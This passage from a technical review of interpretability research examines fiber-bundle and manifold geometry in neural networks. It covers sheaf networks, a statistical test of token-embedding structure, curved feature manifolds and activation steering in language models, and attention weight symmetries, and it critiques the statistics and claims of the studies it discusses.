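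Liu constructed a case where they cannot. A classifier receives eight noisy copies of a signal, each rotated by a different angle. When the angles were spread evenly around a circle, the copies canceled out in a network that averaged them without aligning them, and it scored 49 percent, which is chance. A network with learned maps scored over 99 percent. When the signal had the same direction in every copy, removing the learned maps from the trained network still lowered accuracy to 77 percent, but a network trained without them reached 99.9 percent.

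Of Liu's five real benchmarks, only Roman-Empire showed a lasting advantage for maps tied to particular edges. There, the full network was 6.75 percentage points more accurate than one that reassigned its maps to random edges at every pass, and 3.91 points more accurate than one with shared maps and about as many parameters. This is good evidence that edge-specific maps help on that task, but it isn't evidence for holonomy, because the maps were unrestricted 8 × 8 matrices and no control changed only the loop products.

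*Sheaf Neural Networks with Connection Laplacians* (2022) calculated rotations from the data before training. These rotations matched or beat learned maps on most datasets and consistently beat random maps. *Sheaf-MPNN* (2026) cites a finding that identity maps are competitive on standard benchmarks where neighboring nodes tend to have different labels, and concludes that the value of a learned sheaf depends strongly on the task.

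### Two recent bundle designs

*Are Common Substructures Transferable?* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAUGE, a network pretrained on several graphs and then adapted to new ones. Each node i has a 512-dimensional vector z_i and a 16-dimensional fiber, whose perpendicular axes are the columns of a matrix Q_i. The paper defines the "pseudo parallel transport" between neighbors i and j as P = Q_iᵀQ_j. GAUGE projects each message onto the sender's fiber, then sends it as a 512-dimensional vector. It uses P only to determine how strongly a node's axes move toward those of each neighbor, and never multiplies a message by P.

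These strengths depend on tr P, which is not gauge-invariant. If two neighbors have the same two-dimensional fiber but their bases differ in the sign of one axis, P is diag(1, −1) and its trace is 0 instead of 2. At the published settings, the neighbor's weight before normalization is then about a seventh of what it would be with matching signs.

GAUGE had the highest accuracy in seven of eight tests with one or five labeled examples per class. On the citation graph PubMed with one example per class, it scored 61.3 percent, and the best of the 16 competing models scored 56.8. However, Sun and colleagues compare GAUGE only with other complete models and report no results for a version that gives all neighbors equal weight or all nodes the same axes. The gains could therefore come from the pretraining, the projection or some other part of the design.

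*Consistent Geometric Deep Learning via Hilbert Bundles and Cellular Sheaves* starts from a smooth surface with a fiber at each point. The fibers can be infinite-dimensional, so each can contain, for example, a whole time series. The method samples points from the surface and connects them into a graph. Each edge map transports a signal from one of the edge's two points to the midpoint of the path between them, so F_vᵀF_u transports the signal along the whole path and multiplies it by the edge's weight. As the samples become denser, the graph network converges to the network on the smooth surface.

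This theorem applies to both flat and curved connections, so it does not show that curvature improves predictions. The paper also compares the networks on traffic forecasting with models that have other built-in assumptions, to isolate the benefit of the bundle. This comparison isolates the effect of transport only if one of those models is the same network with identity transports.

### What an intervention needs in an ordinary network

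Detecting holonomy in a vision or language model does not show that the model's computation depends on it. The sheaf networks developed twist even where they had learned nothing useful, although their transports were part of the forward pass. In an ordinary network, the transports exist only in the investigator's analysis, so an intervention cannot replace the connection and has to change the activations or the layers.

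For Richards's loops in Gemma 2 2B, one could replace the layer with its linear approximation near the center of each loop. That would remove the curvature, but also every other nonlinear effect, much as Synchronized Flat changed single edges along with loops. A more selective test would add a small term to the layer's output, perpendicular to the surface and to its existing bends. If x and y are the coordinates in the plane, a term proportional to x² bends the surface like a gutter and leaves the curvature at the center unchanged, while a term proportional to xy changes it. If the two terms, at equal size, changed the model's next-token predictions equally, that would be evidence against a special role for curvature.

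## A statistical test of the bundle hypothesis on token embeddings

The studies so far chose a base and its fibers and then examined the transport between the fibers. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) instead tested whether the vectors that four language models assign to their tokens form a bundle at all. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to disprove, is that these vectors lie on a smooth fiber bundle. They rejected it at 23 of about 165,000 tokens and rejected the narrower hypothesis of a smooth manifold at 195, but chance alone would produce about 165 manifold rejections at their threshold. They also claim that prompts containing the rejected tokens get less stable responses, but they did not test this.

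### Dimension from neighbor counts

A language model stores one learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of these vectors, each with 768 entries. When the model reads a text, it first looks up each token's vector, so the same token always enters the network as the same vector.

The vectors may occupy only a small part of the space around them, and counting neighbors can reveal its dimension. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of points within that distance. On a plane, doubling the radius quadruples the area of the disc and so quadruples the count. In d dimensions the count is N(r) = c·r^d for some constant c, and therefore

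log N(r) = log c + d log r.

On a plot of log N against log r, the slope is the dimension.

A thin ribbon looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from afar. Let a long ribbon be 2 units wide, with 100 points per unit of area, and count outward from a point on its midline:

| Radius | Points within the radius | Growth from the previous radius | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79 | | |
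| 1 | 314 | × 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 765 | × 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1,583 | × 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 3,192 | × 2.0 | 1.01 |

The disc fits inside the ribbon up to radius 1, and the slope is 2. Beyond that, enlarging the disc adds points only along the ribbon's length, so the slope falls toward 1.

Robinson and colleagues use a similar strip to explain their null hypothesis. The strip is a bundle whose base is the long direction and whose fibers are the short segments across it. In their interpretation, the base often represents the signal in the data and the fibers represent noise. The data then form a bundle if the noise has the same number of dimensions everywhere.

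### What the null hypothesis allows

Robinson and colleagues call the token space T and the base S, and require a smooth map from T onto S whose Jacobian has rank dim S at every point. This definition is broader than that of a bundle. The U-shaped region with its height function satisfies it, although its horizontal slices consist of one segment at some heights and two at others. Ordinary manifolds satisfy it too, since T can be its own base. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore also rules out true bundles and manifolds.

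Their main theorem bounds the share of T within distance r of a token. Up to some distance ρ, this share grows at most in proportion to r^(dim T). Beyond ρ, the additional share grows at most in proportion to (r − ρ)^(dim S). Because dim S cannot exceed dim T, Robinson and colleagues conclude that the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

The slope would rise if a ribbon ended in a thin line. Each fiber is a segment in the ribbon but a single point in the line, so its dimension jumps where they join, as happens with the inputs that a ReLU layer merges. Around a point on the line near the join, the slope is 1 at first and rises when the growing circle reaches the ribbon. Around a point well inside the ribbon, the slope falls from 2 to 1 as usual. The same shape fails the test at one point and passes at another, so passing is not evidence of a bundle.

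The theorem holds only for radii below the shape's reach, which is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the shape. A sphere of radius 1 has reach 1, because its center is equally far from the entire surface. If a sheet folds back on itself, its reach is at most half the gap between the layers. A larger ball can include points from the other layer, which steepens the slope even though the sheet is smooth. A rejection therefore means that the token space near that token either is singular (not smooth, as at a cusp or where a line meets a ribbon) or curves more sharply than the assumed reach allows.

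Uneven density can also steepen the slope, a weakness the paper does not discuss. Suppose the points lie on a flat plane but are ten times as dense beyond distance 1 from a token as within it. Between radius 1 and radius 2, the count grows by a factor of 31 instead of 4, and the slope is about 5. A density that changes smoothly but quickly has a similar effect. The theorem does not exclude this, because it gives only upper limits that apply at small radii. A token in a sparse area next to a dense cluster could therefore fail the test even on a flat surface.

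### The test step by step

Robinson and colleagues apply the same procedure to each model:

1. They compute the distance between every pair of tokens. GPT-2 has about 1.3 billion pairs, and this step takes up nearly all of the 12 hours that a model needs on a desktop processor.
2. For every token, they plot the logarithm of the number of neighbors against the logarithm of the radius. They test only radii below an estimated reach, which they judge by inspecting these plots for a random sample of tokens.
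3. They look for changes of slope at smaller and larger radii, and compare the slopes on either side.
4. If a slope changes significantly in either direction, they reject the manifold hypothesis at that token. If it rises significantly, they also reject the bundle hypothesis, for smaller or larger radii depending on where the rise occurs. The threshold is a p-value of 0.001.

Three tokens from GPT-2 illustrate this. The curve for # has a slope of about 53 with no notable change. The curve for ¢ changes slope at a radius of about 3.9 in a way that a bundle allows. The curve for $ changes slope at 3.8 and again at 4.0, and the second change is a rise. None of these changes reaches the 0.001 threshold, so the examples only show the kinds of change the test is meant to detect. Small and large radii can also be close together, since at a slope of 53 the number of neighbors grows about 15-fold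 between radius 3.8 and radius 4.0.

### The rejected tokens

The paper covers GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In the table, the column for chance is simply one thousandth of the vocabulary:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Manifold rejections expected by chance | Bundle rejections, smaller radii | Bundle rejections, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
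| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for about 0.1 percent of tokens in each model. It rejects the bundle hypothesis most often in GPT-2, for 0.04 percent of tokens, and never in Pythia. Robinson and colleagues write that bundle rejections are more frequent at larger radii, but their table lists 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

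They suggest that words with several meanings cause some of the irregularities. Among the tokens for which the test rejects the bundle hypothesis, "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or to money. But "laughable", which has the lowest p-value at smaller radii, has only one common meaning. Many ordinary English words have several meanings, so these examples are weak evidence without a count of how often such words occur among tokens that pass the test.

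The paper also reports that the irregular tokens in GPT-2 can appear only at the beginning of a word, but its list marks only 45 of the 68 entries this way. Without the share of such tokens in the whole vocabulary, which the paper does not give, we can't tell whether that is unusual. The list also contains "laughable" and "Thankfully" twice each, so the 68 rejections may involve only 66 different tokens.

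Most tokens have a much higher estimated dimension at smaller radii than at larger ones. In GPT-2, the median is 389 at smaller radii and 14 at larger ones. In Llemma 7B, at least three quarters of tokens have an estimated dimension of 4,096 or more at smaller radii, and at least three quarters have 14 or less at larger radii. At least half of its tokens must therefore drop from 4,096 or more to 14 or less. Under the stated rule, a significant drop rejects the manifold hypothesis, yet the test rejects it for only 33 tokens.

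The likely reason is that the slope estimate of 4,096 is unreliable. At that slope, the count would grow from one token to the entire vocabulary while the radius increased by only 0.25 percent. Random vectors with thousands of entries are all about equally far apart, so steep slopes can appear even if the vectors have no special arrangement. The value also equals the number of entries in each vector, which suggests the estimate reached its ceiling.

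### Rejections expected by chance

Even if every token had a smooth neighborhood, a correctly calibrated test with a threshold of 0.001 would reject about one token in a thousand. Across the four models, that is about 165 tokens; the paper reports 195 manifold rejections. The expected number would be the same if neighboring tokens gave related results, but testing two slope changes per token would make it larger. This comparison with chance is not from the paper or any other publication.

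Robinson and colleagues write that the smallest p-values they report account for multiple testing but do not describe the correction. If they had corrected for the number of tokens, the close match with the uncorrected chance level would be a coincidence. The individual p-values also mostly look uncorrected. About 25 GPT-2 tokens and 16 Mistral tokens would be expected to have p-values between 0.0005 and 0.001 by chance, and the lists contain 24 and 16. Llemma 7B fits less well, with 5 tokens compared with an expected 16.

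The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false rejection in a model below 5 percent, a token's p-value must be below about 0.000001 in the two larger vocabularies and 0.0000016 in the two smaller ones. If the published p-values are uncorrected, seven of the 195 manifold rejections meet this standard, with at least one in each model. Only one of the 23 bundle rejections meets it, for the token "Xan" in GPT-2.

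The number of bundle rejections expected by chance is harder to calculate. The test will almost never reject the bundle hypothesis by chance for a token whose slope clearly falls, but it can for one whose slope is constant. The expected number therefore lies between zero and the number for a test of constant slopes, and 23 rejections are compatible with that range. Running the program on artificial points from a smooth surface of known shape would show how often it rejects by mistake. The paper uses an artificial strip to show that the slopes can be recovered, but it reports no rate of false rejections.

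Chance may also explain a difference between models. Robinson and colleagues report that Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B have identical sets of tokens but different irregular tokens, and they attribute this to the models' training. However, two random selections of 33 and 40 tokens from 32,016 would usually have no token in common.

### From irregular tokens to unstable responses

Robinson and colleagues conclude in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract that if two prompts mean the same thing and one contains an irregular token, the response to the prompt with that token will probably be less stable. They base this on a mathematical argument and leave experiments on response variability to future work.

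One possible objection is that context settles a token's meaning and so removes the problem. The paper responds by treating a prompt of w tokens as a point of T^w. It argues that if T is not a manifold, then T^w cannot be a manifold for every w, so even if some prompt length removed the singularities, a longer prompt would bring them back. The proof relies on a lemma that if X and X × Y are manifolds, then Y is too. This lemma is false in general. The standard counterexample is Bing's dogbone space, which is not a manifold even though its product with a line is four-dimensional Euclidean space.

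The conclusion does hold without the lemma, though, for the irregularity that the test looks for. If T has dimension 1 in one place and dimension 2 in another, then T^w, the space of sequences of w tokens, has regions of every dimension from w to 2w. But a point in T^w is only a list of separately embedded tokens, and does not include what the model computes when it combines them.

A further theorem concerns the model's output. It states that a generic transformer carries the shape of T^w into its output without merging points if one collects m output tokens, where

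2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w.

Here ℓ is the number of entries in an embedding, and d is the dimension of a manifold that contains the token space. For Mistral 7B, with w = ℓ = 4,096 and d = 48, the left side is 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT-2, with w = 1,024, ℓ = 768 and d = 389, 1,038 output tokens are needed, which is more than w. With d = 14, the dimension from larger radii, GPT-2 needs only 38.

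"Generic" means the result holds for typical functions, so it need not hold for a particular trained model. Applying it to one resembles arguing that weight matrices have full rank because random matrices do. A map of this kind also preserves only topological features. It can straighten a cusp or a sharp bend, either of which may cause a rejection, but it cannot turn a line joined to a ribbon into a smooth surface.

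Even if a singularity persists, it does not imply unstable responses. A transformer's output probabilities vary continuously with its input vectors, including at singular points of the token space, just as the height of a point on a cone varies gradually across the tip. Robinson and colleagues would also have to show that the output changes faster near irregular tokens than near others, which depends on the transformer's Jacobian and not on the shape of the token set.

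A direct test would use pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "affect" and "influence", and measure how much the responses vary over repeated samples. It would need control pairs in which neither word is irregular. The words should also be equally common, because a model gets less training on rare tokens and may handle them less reliably for that reason alone.

Related work by the same group does not fill this gap. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) report in *The structure of the token space for large language models* that the estimated dimension and curvature of the token space correlate with how fluently GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B write, but fluency is different from the stability of responses to particular prompts. Dey et al. (2024) also relate geometric estimates to model behavior. The bundle test seems to have no independent replications or published criticism.

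Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, proved the theorem on which the result about outputs depends. They also estimated the dimension of the token space from a model's responses to prompts and compared these estimates with ones from its embedding table, using 100 tokens chosen at random and 100 known to have a low dimension. They typically found two distinct dimensions, one at small radii and one at large radii. They describe the space near one token as a negatively curved surface thickened by a high-dimensional sphere, which is locally a product of a base and a fiber, as in a bundle.

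### A point set is not a connection

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve if the curve can bend sharply enough, so the points alone don't determine a dimension. We can meaningfully ask whether tokens form a manifold only after fixing a scale and a limit on bending. The assumed reach sets that limit, so it matters a great deal, and an estimate made by eye is a weak basis for the test.

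The test also covers only the input table. From the first transformer layer on, a token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so one token can produce many different vectors. These could lie on a smooth shape even if the input vectors do not, and researchers have found smooth curves in later layers. Conversely, a smooth set of input vectors could develop folds or changes of dimension as it passes through the network.

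Robinson and colleagues use the word "bundle" for a set of points and its map onto a base. Their test doesn't carry vectors from one fiber to another, so it has no connection or holonomy. A cylinder and a Möbius strip of the same width would give the same neighbor counts at small radii, although only the cylinder is a trivial bundle. Over a base with two or more dimensions, the same bundle can have a flat or a curved connection, and neighbor counts do not distinguish between them.

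A rejection would not refute the holonomy studies of language models either, because Richards and Javidnia chose their fibers themselves and gave them all the same dimension. One could attach the same vector space to every token, however irregularly the tokens are arranged, and define transport between neighboring tokens as sheaf networks do between nodes. A singular token space would be a problem only for someone who used it as a smooth base, since there may be no smooth surface near a singularity on which to draw small loops.

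## Curved feature manifolds in language models

In the layers after the embedding table, researchers have found smooth curves that represent dates, ages and positions in a text. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists loops for days of the week and months of the year, and open curves for years in history and the number of characters in a line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found similar shapes by varying one continuous quantity, such as temperature, in a fixed sentence template.

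These shapes, called feature manifolds, are the best-documented geometry in language models. Most are one-dimensional, so they cannot have intrinsic curvature. Evidence for a connection would have to come from comparing copies of such a curve in different contexts, and little such evidence exists so far.

### Steering along the weekday ring

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. The usual method adds a multiple of a fixed vector, which moves activations along a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this with moving along a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which day of the week comes a given number of days after another and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. Then they fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial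 pieces, through the seven averages. The curve forms a loop with the days in calendar order. Months also form a loop, while letters and ages form open curves.

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered from Monday to Thursday along the curve, the model's probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days. They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output distributions and scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from that curve, so lower scores are better. The last two columns show how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

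| Task | Score, curved path | Score, straight path | Correlation, distance along curve | Correlation, straight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curved path has a built-in advantage because it passes through or near the average activations for the days in between, where one would expect natural outputs. A path of straight segments joining the same averages would be a fairer comparison than a single straight line.

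The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Any two curves of equal length have the same intrinsic geometry, so comparing distances along them tests only whether the values are similarly spaced. If the 26 letters were evenly spaced on one curve and the gaps on the other alternated between 1 and 2, the correlation would still be about 0.999.

In a more convincing reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose paths along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. For weekdays, the resulting activation paths matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

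Other studies support steering along curved paths. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions followed a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line to move the mean from 300 to 500 also increased the variance, while steering along the curve kept the distribution's shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports the most consistent gains from curved steering where activations are most strongly curved, in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

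### Seven states or a continuous ring

A spline also assigns activations to the gaps between the days, where there may be no data. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether these intermediate points are meaningful in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The results below are for Llama.

They moved the activation of a weekday token around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. The norm of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28, which measures how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28, showed the same pattern, with a minimum at each of the seven days. These regions of low sensitivity also extended radially inward and outward from the ring. Steering at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, gave a smoother response, but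 that layer is close to the output and may mostly represent the answer.

If the gaps between weekdays on the ring represented time, late Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues combined each weekday with 22 clock times and found that 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but a step of the same size off the ring, in a direction that separates late from early hours, changed it by one to two hours.

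The weekday ring therefore seems to be seven clusters arranged in a circle. This does not rule out continuous curves for quantities that take many values.

### The character-count curve

The most thoroughly studied of these quantities is the number of characters in a line of text. Many documents break lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model needs the current line's length, the usual width and the length of the next word, but it receives text as tokens, without their character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, using prose rewrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

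"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance in these averages. The averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three components. A linear regression also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which is consistent with a bent curve that advances steadily in one direction. Ten sparse features divide the curve into overlapping ranges, which become wider at higher counts.

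Gurnee and colleagues then showed that the curve plays a causal role in the task by intervening on it. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace greatly increased the prediction error only where the next token was a line break.

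T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping setup with openly available models and also found features that respond most strongly in the middle of a range of positions. Larger models were not always better at predicting line breaks, so model size alone does not explain the ability.

### Why the curves bend

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model represents 150 counts along a curve that bends through a few dimensions, so that nearby counts have similar vectors and distant counts do not. In their account, this is a compromise between using one direction and using 150. With a single direction, the vectors would have to become very long to keep neighboring counts distinguishable, and transformer layers rescale vectors before using them, which removes most differences in length. Using 150 perpendicular directions would avoid both problems but take up too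 much of the residual stream.

A closed curve in six dimensions shows what the bending achieves:

γ(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √3.

The cosine similarity between two points separated by s is (cos s + cos 2s + cos 3s)/3. For points 10 degrees apart this is 0.930, compared with 0.985 on an ordinary circle, so neighbors are easier to distinguish. The similarity falls to zero at 45 degrees instead of 90, reaches about −0.44 near 75 degrees, and returns to zero at 120. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they call ringing.

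The ripples can be derived from an ideal set of vectors in which each is similar only to its neighbors. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest sine and cosine waves, which produces ripples known as ringing. Ripples also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbors and repelled the others. The real count curve is close to the wave construction, since sine and cosine waves explain at most 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

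In the wave construction, rotating the three planes of γ by s, 2s and 3s sends every γ(t) to γ(t + s), so a single linear map can slide the whole curve along itself. The simulated curves generally lack this property.

### Attention heads that match two curves

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such a map to detect that a line is nearly full. Besides the curve for the current character count, the model has a second curve for line width, stored at the line-break tokens. An attention head compares a vector x at the current token with a vector y at an earlier token by computing the score (W_Q x) · (W_K y), where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. A high score makes the head read from the earlier token.

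Suppose both curves are circles on which one character corresponds to 2 degrees. If the head rotates the count curve forward by 10 degrees, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50, and a count of 75 with a width of 80. The score is therefore highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. If each quantity were a single number, the score could only be proportional to their product, and it would increase steadily instead of peaking near the end of the line.

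Gurnee and colleagues found several such heads in one layer, each with a different offset. The first head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but the sum of three heads distinguishes these cases. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

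These heads are the closest thing found so far to a learned transport map, because the network's own weights match the points of one curve with those of another. They differ from a connection because each head uses the rotated vectors only to compute a score and does not write them to the current token. Each head also matches unequal values of count and width, with its own offset between them. Going from count to width with one head's map and back with another's would shift the count by the difference between their offsets, which is not holonomy.

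### Bent curves and curved surfaces

The ring, the helix and the rippled count curve are evidence of smooth manifolds but not of a curved connection, because a curve has no intrinsic curvature. Even a rotation measured around the entire weekday ring would not be evidence of curvature, because the loop cannot shrink to a point within the ring and a flat connection could produce the same rotation. Steering along a curve moves a point rather than carrying a vector, so it does not test parallel transport.

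Wurgaft and colleagues studied a surface, which could be intrinsically curved. They assigned arbitrary words to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a sequence of words from a random walk on the grid. The model's activations for these words formed a two-dimensional sheet. They could steer along one grid direction with little change in the other.

The paper describes the sheet as roughly hemispherical and attributes its shape to the walk, which visits inner nodes more often than outer ones. A hemisphere is intrinsically curved, but a map drawn from distances along the sheet looks like a clean grid, which suggests that the sheet is close to flat. Separate control of two directions doesn't show which is right, because curved surfaces also have coordinates, such as latitude and longitude. The paper reports no measurement of the sheet's intrinsic curvature. Carrying a tangent vector around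 loops of different sizes would measure it, but the result would describe the shape of the sheet, not a transport rule that the model applies.

Curved steering can also bring in intrinsic curvature through its mathematics. Wurgaft and colleagues describe their curved paths as shortest paths under the metric

G(h) = I / (α e^(−E(h)) + β),

where e^(−E(h)) is large where natural activations are common, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through sparse regions count as longer, so the shortest path stays near the data. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, generalize this idea to tasks without labeled averages or a known cyclic order. A metric that varies in this way usually has intrinsic curvature. However, that curvature depends on the formula the researchers chose, and steering uses only the shortest paths.

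### Rotated copies across contexts

In a bundle model, the contexts would be the base, and each fiber would contain its own copy of the same curve. Copies rotated relative to one another would be evidence that a model needs a transport rule between contexts. If the copies differ only by a shift, the flat rule is sufficient, because a shift doesn't change the difference between two points.

The closest test of this in natural text is by Gupta and colleagues. They collected 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday, fitted the weekday directions on a third of them and tested on the rest. For each excerpt, they swapped in the other six days, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text. Different contexts shifted all seven days together without rotating them along the ring, which supports the flat rule. But skip connections make this result more likely, since replacing Monday with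 Tuesday adds the same difference of embeddings to the residual stream in every context.

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) provides the strongest hint of rotated copies. It compared how BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models represent the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks such as counting, comparison and arithmetic. The arrangements had nearly the same shape in every task, with an average misfit of about 0.010 after Procrustes alignment, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of one task usually captured less than 20 percent of another task's variance, yet canonical correlations between tasks were mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. Rotated copies would show this pattern of similar shapes in different subspaces.

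However, the researchers computed the subspaces from activations they had not averaged over sentences, so some of the variance reflects the wording of each task rather than the numbers. The subspaces for two tasks could therefore overlap little even if their number curves pointed in the same directions. Nine points also determine a rotation in at most eight directions. The study did not test whether a fitted map carries a steering vector from one task to another.

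The same researchers studied about 1,000 words in 23 models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). They measured how each word's activation moves when a neutral prompt is replaced with one about, for example, the word's sensory properties. The movements typically deviate from their average direction by 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Context therefore adds a common shift and also moves each word differently. If a context applied the same rotation A and shift b to every activation, a word at r would move by (A − I)r + b, which also varies by word. Many other rules would also produce varying movements. Fitting A and b on some words and then predicting how others move would test this rule.

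Some character-count features in the line-breaking study are active over the same range of counts but respond most strongly to different line widths. One could also fit a separate count curve for each width and check whether the curves are rotated relative to each other. The published curve averages over all widths, which would hide any such rotation.

### Moving a steering vector between contexts

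A direct test would be to take a steering vector from one context, move it with a map fitted on other concepts, and use it in a second context of the same model. The moved vector should work better there than the unmoved one. No published experiment seems to make this comparison. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses different steering vectors for different groups of activations, but it computes each from its own pair of groups instead of carrying a vector between contexts. Its "optimal transport" is a way of pairing groups and is unrelated to parallel transport.

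Researchers have moved steering vectors between models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) moves them from small models to large ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) has the most thorough controls. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families.

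To score a moved vector, they recorded how it changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words and compared this with the effect of the receiving model's own vector. The rank correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the best linear map at middle depth, and 0.72 and 0.78 in late layers. A rotation fitted on mismatched words gave a correlation of zero or below. A fitted map can therefore transfer useful steering vectors between models whose coordinates are unrelated. Contexts within one model share a residual stream, so the unmoved vector is a much stronger baseline there.

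The possible gain from moving the vector depends on the angle between the copies. If they are rotated by θ, the unmoved vector's component in the right direction is cos θ times its length, or 94 percent at 20 degrees and 50 percent at 60. The average mismatch between neighboring clusters in Javidnia's study of Llama corresponds to about 23 degrees if it is spread evenly, which would leave 92 percent of the length in the right direction. An experiment would therefore need enough prompts to detect a difference in effect strength of less than a tenth.

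The controls should include the second context's own vector, a map fitted on mismatched concepts, and a random direction of the same length. The random direction matters because *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that on several tasks even a random direction can steer a model if its strength is adjusted for each context. Every vector should therefore get the same tuning.

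A success would show that a feature's direction depends on context, but testing for curvature would require a third context. Researchers could then move the vector from context A to C both directly and through B, and compare the results. The comparison also depends on how the maps are fitted. Murphy and Brostow's vector for a word is Jᵀu, where u is the word's output vector and J is a Jacobian averaged over contexts. Averaging within each context instead would make the map from A to B equal to J_Bᵀ(J_Aᵀ)⁻¹ for every word, provided J_A is invertible. Composing these maps around any loop gives the identity, so they could reveal context-dependent directions but never curvature.

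## Attention as transport and weight symmetries as fibers

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another, and researchers have described it with fiber bundles in two different ways. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, build a bundle out of the network's weights, in which each fiber contains all the weight settings that make the network compute the same function. A theorem supports their description, but the symmetry behind it changes nothing in the residual stream. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, claim that attention carries vectors between tokens as a connection does. The formula for attention fits this claim only without several properties of parallel transport, and their experiments cannot distinguish a curved space from a flat one.

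### Weights that compute the same function

With token vectors x written as rows, an attention head's score for tokens i and j compares a query, x_i W_Q, with a key, x_j W_K, each with d_k entries:

s_ij = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ.

The attention score depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible d_k × d_k matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K A^(−T), where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of A, changes the product to W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. This equals W_Q W_Kᵀ, so every score stays the same. For example, if tokens, queries and keys are all single numbers, the weights 3 and 5 give the score 15 x_i x_j. Multiplying the first weight by 2 and dividing the second by 2 gives 6 and 2.5, whose product is still 15.

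The head uses the scores to average the value vectors x_j W_V, then multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Replacing W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹W_O also leaves the output unchanged for any invertible B, as does reordering the heads. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) points out the parallel with gauge symmetry in particle physics, and *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows that the largest symmetry group of multi-head attention consists of just these changes.

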